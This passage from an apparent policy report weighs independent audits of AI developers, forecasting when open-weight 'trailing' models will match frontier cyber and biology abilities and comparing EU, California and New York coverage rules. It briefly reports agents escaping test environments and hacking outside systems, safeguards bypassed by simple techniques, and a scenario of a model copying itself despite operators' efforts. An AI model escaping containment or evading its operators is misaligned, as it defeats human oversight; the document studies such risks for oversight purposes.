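American lawmakers could also restrict open weights directly. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. A ban would keep some American models from becoming public but would not stop developers in other countries from training and releasing theirs.

### What could make it shorter

Cheaper training is the best-supported reason to expect that trailing developers will be capable of significant risk a year from now. If Lambert's guess about the size of Mythos is even roughly right, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on exploits with about a twenty-fifth of the parameters. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for such a small model doing so well is that Z.ai, whose models go back to 2021, is very good at its work. Less experienced trailing developers may therefore take longer to repeat this result.

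More computing power would let trailing developers reach today's frontier sooner, but it would shorten their lag behind the leaders by less, because the leaders are buying chips too.

A leak or theft of a leader's weights would shorten the lag the most, but nobody can forecast one reliably.

If the leaders slowed down, the followers would close the gap in scores. Cloutier and colleagues give an example from 2024, when OpenAI concentrated on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster. By December, DeepSeek's V3 had almost caught up with GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on their tests. But a slowdown would not by itself help the followers reach the leaders' current level sooner. It could delay them slightly, because the leaders would produce fewer new ideas to copy.

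Over the coming year, these forces are more likely to shift the date of a match by a few months than to prevent one. A match would be prevented only if work at several companies in more than one country were interrupted for a long time, or if followers could not reproduce an advance made last month.

### What other forecasters expected

In April, Lambert forecast that open models would reproduce a leader's new ability six to 18 months after it became available inside the leader's company. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, GLM-5.3 appeared six months later, at the start of that range, and Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared a little over eight months later.

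*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) made a more aggressive forecast. It extended a line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. When the date came, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still about three months behind on Raschka's related index. Dborin had not taken the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. The lag had fallen sharply in coding, from 15 months to one or two, but had grown moderately on most other tests. The average was the better guide, and it is very close to the lags of 4.7 and 4.9 months in the recent cyber matches.

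Companies' plans can also serve as forecasts, though companies have an interest in sounding ambitious. In the summer, Z.ai planned to release an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of 2026, according to thenote.app's *China's new open-source model*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only partly met that goal in August, when it beat Fable 5 on one of the company's two cyber tests. In November, a Moonshot model matched the newer Fable 5.1 on Raschka's general index. An open-weight rival to Fable therefore arrived by Z.ai's deadline, though partly through Moonshot's work.

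Lawfare goes further and argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It gives no date, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for home computers trail the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, and holds for hacking as well as general ability, desktop models would reach Mythos 5's level by about June 2027. Neither condition is certain, and GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary home computer.

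### Judgements for December 2027

In cyber, an open-weight model has about a 75% chance of matching the best public models of November 2026 in independent tests by the end of September 2027, and about a 90% chance by December. Safeguards are unlikely to offset this, since simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues. The damage attackers will do is much harder to predict because it depends on how fast people fix and update their software. Both estimates should fall sharply if no trailing model has clearly improved on Kimi K3.1 Pro in government tests by June 2027, because that would mean trailing developers' own progress had stalled.

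The biology forecast starts from GPT-5.5, which outscored expert virologists on written laboratory questions in April 2026. A lag of four to ten months would put trailing developers at that level between August 2026 and February 2027. They would miss it in December 2027 only if their lag in biology were 20 months, twice the longest estimate for general ability. There is about an 85% chance that at least one will reach it by then. This estimate is less certain than the cyber estimate because no public test directly compares leading and trailing developers in biology, and developers could remove dangerous biology from their training data. SecureBio could resolve much of this uncertainty by testing the best open-weight models with their refusals removed. A score well below GPT-5.5's would lower the estimate.

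We have low confidence about whether such a model would enable a novice to make a dangerous virus. The most useful evidence would be a controlled trial in which novices attempted harmless but comparable laboratory work, some with a trailing model and some without. If the novices with the model did much better, biology would be at least as urgent as cyber.

There is perhaps an 80% chance that trailing developers will have small failures of control within the year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). One of the escapes involved Kimi K3. As trailing models become able to work alone for longer, their developers should expect more such cases.

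A severe, lasting loss of control that begins with a trailing model is much less likely, probably below 5% by December 2027. This is the least certain of the estimates because no one has measured how far trailing developers lag in abilities such as self-replication. The estimate would need to rise substantially if a trailing model copied itself to outside computers and kept running there despite its operators' efforts to stop it, or if AI research allowed a trailing developer to overtake the leaders.

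## Who is audited now, and whom do the rules leave out?

The deepest independent assessments of AI companies so far have covered the three leading developers and Meta. Outsiders test Chinese developers' models, mostly after release, and there is no known audit of SpaceXAI or Mistral. California and New York require large developers to disclose their safety practices but do not require audits. The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators, but as of January 2026 neither Meta nor any Chinese developer had signed it.

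### The supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues base their estimate of a few hundred specialists on the sizes of the main organisations in January 2026. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their models, had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. The British government's AISI had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. CAISI, its American counterpart, had far fewer resources.

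METR has since grown. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), it hired research, operations and policy staff between March and June, and gave full-time jobs to some of its contractors. It did not publish a new staff total. Because the contractors already worked for METR, its capacity probably grew less than its number of employees.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models. Refusing payment protects its independence but means that it can grow only as fast as donors allow. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026.

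An AAL-1 audit, the most basic of the four levels, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they stress that their figures are very uncertain. One AAL-1 audit for each of the three leaders and the nine main trailing developers would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million. That is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget, so money is not the main obstacle to basic audits of the whole field. But an AAL-1 audit covers only one system, and its findings go out of date quickly, so each developer would need several a year.

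Skilled people are harder to find. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. If those six did nothing else, Anthropic alone would take up between 12% and 29% of the staff METR had in January.

Brundage and colleagues think that auditors could probably audit most of the field at the lower levels if they recruited from universities, but could not meet demand if every developer sought the highest level. Conventional security audits are easier to arrange, because many firms already test corporate networks and certify how companies handle data. Few of these audit firms have experience with threats specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights.

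Auditors may also avoid the companies that most need checking, for fear of being sued. An audit firm is tiny compared with an AI developer, and a lawsuit over an honest finding that hurt the developer's sales or share price could cost the firm far more than its fee. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practices.

### METR's pilot with four companies

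Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the broadest assessment to date, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report on all four. Because this pilot assessed companies instead of individual products, METR can repeat it at regular intervals without waiting for a new release.

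The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some of its earlier agreements, but they still had a lot of control. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot without the public finding out. It could also remove or anonymise non-public details about itself, and METR disclosed these changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

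METR acknowledges that depending on the companies' goodwill affected its reporting. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

These terms make it hard to interpret a company's absence from the report. SpaceXAI, Amazon and Mistral may have declined to take part, withdrawn or never received an invitation. METR's approach also rules out comparing the four companies that took part. Meta was the only trailing developer among them, so a comparison would have shown whether it managed its internal models any worse than the leaders did, which would be very useful to anyone deciding where to send auditors.

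### The autumn reviews of Anthropic

Even a leading developer sometimes gets only a quick check. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR based this partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

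METR lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026, but doesn't name the participants. It published at least three assessments in October and November, all about Anthropic, and its access varied widely between them.

The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. The METR team's best guess was that Anthropic was right about its main point, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals nobody intended was low as of July.

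However, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the risk report far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

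That last finding is a strong argument for giving auditors non-public information, because someone with only the public version would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. The verdict also gives reason to worry about trailing developers. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, these developers will lose that protection as their models improve, and most of them have weaker safeguards than Anthropic.

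METR had much deeper access for the two assessments it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

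Anthropic's reason is understandable, since trailing developers do copy what they can learn. But keeping details secret weakens one argument for auditing the leaders first, which is that the lessons will help with weaker models later. The details most useful to a trailing developer's auditors may be the ones a leader most wants to keep secret.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about verification and auditing, because companies do not make precise, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models and scientists have no settled way to measure it. This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where testers can check whether an exploit works, and for information security, where auditors have decades of experience.

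### Chinese developers get tests but no known audits

METR's website lists 15 evaluation reports. Twelve came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and METR did them without the developers' involvement. The latest of these is from June 2025. None of the 15 covers Moonshot or Z.ai, the Chinese developers that have attracted the most attention this year.

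AISI and CAISI have since tested several Chinese models whose weights were public. As a result, there is better public evidence about the hacking ability of Kimi K3 than of Grok or Muse Spark, whose weights are private. But the two institutes published their results after Moonshot had released K3's weights, too late to delay the release. Outside testing also cannot show how Moonshot manages risks internally.

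In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of a Chinese model before its release. Z.ai took a step toward such testing in August, when it decided to give early access to GLM-5.3 to security partners, although it chose the partners itself. Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework mentions third-party audits, but it is unclear whether the auditors would see much non-public information.

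Foreign auditors would face legal obstacles in China. Companies there must store personal information and "important data" locally, and need a security assessment before sending either abroad. American export controls and investment reviews can block similar exchanges in the other direction. Evaluation groups set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards, and its eight founding members are all in the United States or Britain.

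A Chinese auditor would avoid many of these problems. Concordia AI already monitors the risks of models from many developers. But it co-wrote a risk framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, so it would have a conflict of interest if it audited Z.ai against that framework.

### What the laws require

Laws can cover developers that would never volunteer for an assessment. The main laws determine coverage by training compute, revenue or both. The thresholds below are as enacted, but the European Commission can revise the EU's threshold, and California's law provides for an annual review of its definitions.

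**The EU AI Act** applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category. The Commission can also designate a model below that line if it is similarly capable or has a comparable impact. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, even if it releases the weights. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines followed a year later.

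The Act does not require an independent audit, but the EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to requiring one. Signing the code gives a developer an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. With so few specialists available, a company could easily claim it had found none. These evaluations also focus on the model, so they are narrower than an audit of the whole company.

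Mistral and Amazon signed the code in 2025, and SpaceXAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers must still obey the Act if they offer covered models in the EU, but they can try to show compliance in other ways.

**California's SB 53** took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they can comply without involving any.

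**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws rely on disclosure and have nearly the same thresholds, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

Disclosure rules are only as strict as the plans companies write for themselves. Brundage and colleagues find few substantive safety standards in existing regulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic now has a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its voluntary safety policy and sets no binding limits on internal use of its models. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility. An auditor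 who checked Anthropic only against the compliance framework would learn little about how it uses AI internally.

**The White House's 2026 voluntary framework** provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models. The Next Web reported this summer that it did not cover open-source models. That would leave out Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, as well as Amazon's Ergo.

Federal law could also replace some of the state rules. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked this autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing.

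China also regulates its developers. Graham Webster of Stanford University told reporters that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in cyber or biology, according to The Next Web.

The next table shows which trailing developers each rule is likely to cover. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so some entries are informed guesses. The last row is a proposal, not a law.

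| Rule | Coverage test | Independent check required? | Trailing developers probably covered | Trailing developers probably left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Only for code signatories, with exceptions | SpaceXAI, Meta, Amazon, Moonshot | Developers of smaller, efficient models that the Commission has not designated |
| SB 53, full duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No | SpaceXAI, Meta; perhaps Amazon and Alibaba | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral, Thinking Machines |
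| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | No | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| White House framework | Certain closed models | Voluntary review for cyber risk | Perhaps SpaceXAI and Meta | Developers whose best models are open-weight |
| Brundage and colleagues | No more than a year behind the frontier | AAL-1 | Most of them | Perhaps Mistral |

American laws therefore miss most of the developers whose models have caused the most concern about cyberattacks this year. The EU's rules could reach more of them, particularly if the Commission uses its power to designate models.

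### How compute thresholds go wrong

Compute thresholds miss efficient models. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in pre-training at six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for its R1 reasoning model, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

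6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet R1 came within about four months of OpenAI's o1.

Kimi K3.1 Pro probably falls between the two thresholds. It has nearly three trillion parameters, but large models usually use only a small share of them for each token. If it uses 100 billion per token, Moonshot would reach the EU's threshold after training it on about 17 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model. Reaching California's would take about 170 trillion tokens, though reinforcement learning would also count.

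Distillation makes the problem worse, because the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the distilled model's total. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor's amendments, tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

Compute thresholds also catch models that no longer need much attention. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with almost four times the EU's threshold, but many smaller models have since outperformed it. Regulators accept these errors partly because a developer can estimate its compute before training begins and so know which rules will apply.

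### How revenue thresholds go wrong

Revenue is easy to verify, and a high threshold spares start-ups from paperwork they can't afford, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. Amazon would exceed the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 even if its AI earned nothing, because its shops and cloud business count. Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and Thinking Machines almost certainly earned less than that in 2025, so the law's full duties would not apply to them this year even if their training runs were large enough.

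Revenue thresholds are especially likely to miss open-weight developers, because a company that gives its model away can reach millions of users, including criminals, without earning much from them. They can also miss a company with no product. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, an American company that does not prioritise releasing its models to the public. Outside testing would miss such a company too, because there is no released model to test.

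A revenue test also lags, because it uses the previous year's accounts. A company that grew quickly in 2026 could train and release a dangerous model that year and not come under the full duties until 2027.

### How distance from the frontier goes wrong

The one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover DeepSeek and Z.ai regardless of their compute or revenue. Its main weakness is that other companies' actions can move a developer in or out of coverage.

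If the frontier rises steadily by 14 points a year on the ECI, a one-year limit covers every model within 14 points of the best. In Epoch AI's September scores, seven of the eight trailing models it compared were that close, all except Mistral Medium 3.5. If the frontier rose by 7 points a year instead, the limit would be 7 points, and only Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Grok 4.6 would qualify. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would no longer be covered, although it would be just as dangerous as before.

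Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that a slowdown could leave very few systems covered. That is true if the trailing developers slow down too, but if they kept improving at their old pace, they would get closer to the leaders and more of them would be covered.

Shorter limits are also sensitive to the date and the choice of benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, exceeded the three-month limit within a month of its open release. The proposal's suggested test for the "most advanced" companies avoids this problem by using a one-year lookback period, which would keep Moonshot covered until late 2027.

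Brundage and colleagues suggest that rules cover any company that meets at least one of several tests, with one for general ability and others for particular dangers, so that models dangerous in only one field are included. They also suggest letting technically skilled regulators quickly exempt companies that a rule covers by mistake. Under a separate cyber test, GLM-5.3 could qualify because it can build working exploits, regardless of Z.ai's compute, revenue or general score.

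## Does auditing only the leaders leave a growing gap?

Auditing only the leading developers leaves a growing gap, because the number of unaudited developers with dangerous models rises as the followers catch up. A rule that covers every company within a year of the frontier leaves the same kind of gap, but later. Partial auditing might also push attackers and customers towards unaudited companies. The evidence for that is weaker, because although both groups already use trailing developers' models, price and availability could explain most of that use.

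### A worked example

The gap here is the number of unaudited developers whose models exceed a fixed danger threshold, such as the ability to turn a published software flaw into a working attack. In a hypothetical example, seven developers have lags of 0, 1, 3, 6, 8, 12 and 18 months, and auditors cover only the first four. The leader crosses the threshold in month 0, and each of the others crosses it after its lag.

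| Months since the leader crossed | Developers above the threshold | Audited | Unaudited (the gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

For the first six months, auditors cover every developer above the threshold. After that, the number of unaudited developers above the threshold only grows, unless a developer leaves the field or auditors take on more companies.

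The lags determine when the gap opens, but its final size depends on how many developers the auditors leave out. If every lag were half as long, the gap would open in month 4 and reach three in month 9.

For a single threshold, the gap stops growing at three unaudited developers, but the leader keeps reaching new thresholds. Suppose it crosses another every six months, and count each unaudited developer once for every threshold it has crossed. The total is two after 12 months, five after 18 and eight after 24, and it keeps rising by three every six months.

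With real companies, the gap could open sooner. If auditors covered only the four companies in METR's pilot (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and the others kept the lags implied by Epoch AI's September scores, Moonshot would be the first unaudited company to cross a threshold, four months after the leaders. By month seven, Alibaba, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai would have crossed it too, bringing the gap to five unaudited companies. Those lags are for general ability, so a company could reach a particular threshold in cyber or biology earlier or later.

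### The company that is always 13 months behind

Coverage rules based on distance from the frontier have the same flaw. Under the one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would never cover a company that stayed 13 months behind the frontier, however capable its models became.

Suppose the leader scores 170 on the ECI today and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. The company 13 months behind scores about 155. In 13 months it will reach 170, but the leader will be at 185, so the company will still be excluded under the rule. After five years it will be at about 225, far above today's frontier, without ever having had an audit. A rival 11 months behind the leader would have had audits throughout, although it was only two months ahead of the company.

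Mistral may be a real case of such a gap. Its Medium 3.5 was 16 months behind on Epoch's scale. If the company stayed that far behind, it would match Claude Fable 5.1 (released in September 2026) in about January 2028, and the one-year rule would still not apply to it. Its newer Large 4 may have brought it closer to the leaders.

A longer limit would cover Mistral but miss any company that stayed just beyond it. The main laws instead use fixed compute thresholds, which miss efficient models trained with less compute than the threshold.

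The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are". A coverage rule could therefore apply to any developer whose model reaches a fixed threshold on a test of a dangerous ability. The company 13 months behind would then come under the rule 13 months after the leader. But the list of covered companies would keep growing unless regulators dropped thresholds that no longer mattered.

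The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote in November that people could no longer assume Chinese models "remain safely six months behind the American frontier", particularly in cyber. Their main example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits after about five months. That is close to six months, so the weaker part of the assumption is that such a lag is safe. A model six months behind still crosses every threshold the leaders cross.

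### When the gap would not matter

An old threshold stops mattering if defences make crossing it harmless. Suppose the danger in the example came from a set of software flaws, and every user had installed the fixes by month 10. The developer with an eight-month lag would then have posed this danger for two months, and the developers with lags of 12 and 18 months would never have posed it. Defences against biological weapons take much longer to build, so a gap there is likely to last.

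The gap is also only a count of developers, so one whose model has a thousand users counts the same as one whose model has a hundred million, and an unaudited company with good safeguards counts the same as a careless one. A gap of zero would not mean safety either, because attackers could still download a dangerous model if an audited developer published its weights.

Outside testing, such as the government tests of Kimi K3, fills part of the gap, but it cannot show how a company decides what to release.

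### What audits cost the companies that have them

The example assumes that auditing some developers does not change what the others do. Brundage and colleagues doubt this, because partial coverage puts the cost on careful companies. They also warn of adverse selection, in which buyers cannot tell which companies are safe, so a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less.

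The audit fee is too small to give followers much of an advantage over a leader. Even at the top of the estimated range, a basic audit would cost only about 0.6% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on computing to train GPT-4. The indirect costs could be much larger. Audits take up senior staff's time, and auditors may recommend stricter filters that also block some paying customers. An audit that delayed a release by three weeks would use up more than a tenth of a six-month lead, although a company-wide audit need not coincide with a launch.

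Brundage and colleagues argue plausibly from incentives that audited companies could be at a disadvantage, but they do not measure how much business those companies lose.

A leader that felt this disadvantage might cut corners to keep up, for example by shortening its own tests or pressing its safety team to approve a launch early. Companies recently weakened their pledges to pause development, which is some evidence that competition affects safety commitments. But three of the four companies involved are leaders that compete mainly with one another, so trailing developers may have had little influence, and there is no sign that audits contributed to this.

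Auditors also make it harder for the companies they visit to cut corners, because they can notice a shortened test or a rushed approval. The risk of corner-cutting is therefore a better reason to audit more of the leaders' competitors than to audit the leaders less.

### Customers are choosing cheaper models

The two House committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that both start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems.

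IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the three companies the lawmakers examined use Chinese models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

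Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, because they ran the models on their own or other companies' computers. Sales figures therefore miss much of this use, but other measures suggest that it is large. Qwen alone had over 100,000 adaptations on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In one week of August, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens there and American models 9.17 trillion, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. OpenRouter's users are not typical, however, since many large customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

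This evidence shows that customers use trailing developers' models, but not that they do so because of audits. According to the committees, Chinese developers' prices are low because the developers have state support and are willing to lose money. Those advantages are far larger than an audit fee, so more demanding audits of the leaders would probably add little to the price difference.

Prices could also change. The committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model could take six months but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately, so some customers could leave quickly.

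Even if audits did not cause the shift, it leaves more people dependent on models from unaudited developers. It also weakens audits of companies that build on those models. Brundage and colleagues argue that such an audit is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. By that standard, an audit of Composer 2 could not give full assurance without an examination of Moonshot. Luong adds that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which then attract more users. If so, customers who switch could also help shorten the lag.

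The committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and systematic evaluation of those models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also want an American open-weight alternative, which would address their worries about Beijing but would not by itself close the audit gap. A company that switched from Qwen to Amazon's Ergo would still be using a trailing developer's model, and Amazon was not in METR's pilot.

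### Which models attackers use

Attackers have a reason to move to less guarded models. GLM-5.2, for example, refused none of SaferAI's cyber tasks, according to The Next Web. The House committees estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

This autumn's attacks on South Korean banks are the clearest recent case of attackers using trailing developers' models. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which powered ARTEX, a Chinese tool that tries to break into computer systems on its own. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). All three models come from trailing developers with no known audit. By mid-October the Korean regulator had counted 16 affected financial firms and about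 100,000 exposed personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a separate campaign that also used ARTEX with DeepSeek.

Neither case shows that the attackers switched from a better-guarded model. CrowdStrike thinks the bank attacker was probably a Chinese speaker, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so availability may have mattered more than safeguards. V4.1-Flash is also fast and cheap. The banks may not have been hard targets, since regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

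Attackers still use the leaders' products. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs from attackers' computers that ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Biasini set out to examine cloud services, so the study cannot show how many attackers prefer to run open-weight models themselves. The program's name also does not always identify the model. The attacker in Korea ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 inside Anthropic's Claude Code, and Cursor's own Composer 2 is based on a Moonshot model.

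According to the vendor Transmit Security, CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Forum mentions are a poor measure of use because people also discuss tools that do not work for them. CrowdStrike's data also predate this year's strongest open-weight models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, of illicit distillation, involved its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models. This is what one would expect if strong safeguards push attackers towards other models, in this case from the same company. But Fable was on sale for less than three months of that period, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are not representative. Anthropic also cannot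 tell from its records what happened to attackers who gave up on Claude and moved to a model on their own hardware.

It is therefore plausible that attackers switch to other models when a leading developer tightens its safeguards, but these reports do not measure whether they do. A good test would follow the same groups of attackers before and after such a change and record which models they used.

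Auditing the leaders will probably still reduce damage even if some attackers switch to trailing models, but by less than if none switched. Suppose 100 attackers each do one unit of damage with the leaders' models, and audits lead to safeguards that stop 60 of them. If half of those 60 switch to a trailing model and do three-quarters as much damage with it, the total falls from 100 to 40 + 30 × 0.75 = 62.5. The safeguards then prevent 37.5% of the damage, compared with 60% if one counts only the leaders' models. The benefit would disappear if all 60 switched and did as much damage as before. The outcome could be even worse if they moved to private hardware, where no company could detect them and warn the victims.

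### What audited companies gain

Brundage and colleagues respond to the worry about costs by arguing that audits also help companies win business. Governments and regulated industries could require an audit before they buy a model, and insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited ones. They cite cloud computing as a precedent, where standard assurance reports helped the industry grow by letting customers trust a provider without inspecting its data centres. An audit could also help a business show in court that it had chosen its model with reasonable care.

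How far this offsets the costs probably depends on the customer. A bank or a hospital has regulators to satisfy and a lot to lose from a failure. The companies in the House investigation mostly wanted a cheap model they could adapt. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That is one expert's opinion, but it fits what the committees found.

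An audit also cannot help a developer win sales if buyers do not know which model they are buying. Until the independent developer identified Moonshot's model as the base of Composer 2, Cursor's customers had no way to know they should ask whether Moonshot had been audited. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help audited developers as much as it would expose Chinese ones.

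Leading developers have another reason to want trailing developers audited. Brundage and colleagues point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which set back the whole nuclear industry, including companies with better safety records. Leading AI developers could similarly lose customers after a disaster involving a trailing developer's unaudited model.

They also reply that auditing the leaders helps followers. Auditors who work with several companies can recognise common faults and pass on the remedies, and a developer six months behind could receive a remedy before its model became dangerous enough to need it. But the unaudited developer still has to adopt the remedy, and FAR.AI's tests of closed models suggest that companies often fail to adopt defences their competitors already use.

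## How should limited audit capacity be divided?

Auditors should spend each additional week at the company where they expect it to prevent the most harm, which may not be the most dangerous company. On plausible assumptions, leading developers and trailing closed-weight developers with weak safeguards should come before open-weight developers. The order changes if an open-weight developer lets auditors in before it publishes a model and acts on what they find. Outside tests of every developer's models take little audit capacity and can help decide who gets a full audit.

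### The rule

The value of an audit depends on the chance *p* that a company's models contribute to serious harm over, say, the next year, the size *H* of that harm, the share *s* of it that the audit would prevent, and the cost *c*. The expected harm prevented per unit of cost is

(p × H × s) / c

Many regulators look mainly at *p* and *H*, scoring firms by risk and inspecting the ones with the highest scores. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) uses two invented companies to show why this can waste money. Scatterco poses 90 units of risk and Millco poses 80, so an inspector who goes by risk alone visits Scatterco. But Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites, so spending £5,000 there lowers its risk only to 70. Millco has one site and managers who take advice, so the same £5,000 lowers its risk to 20, a reduction three times as large.

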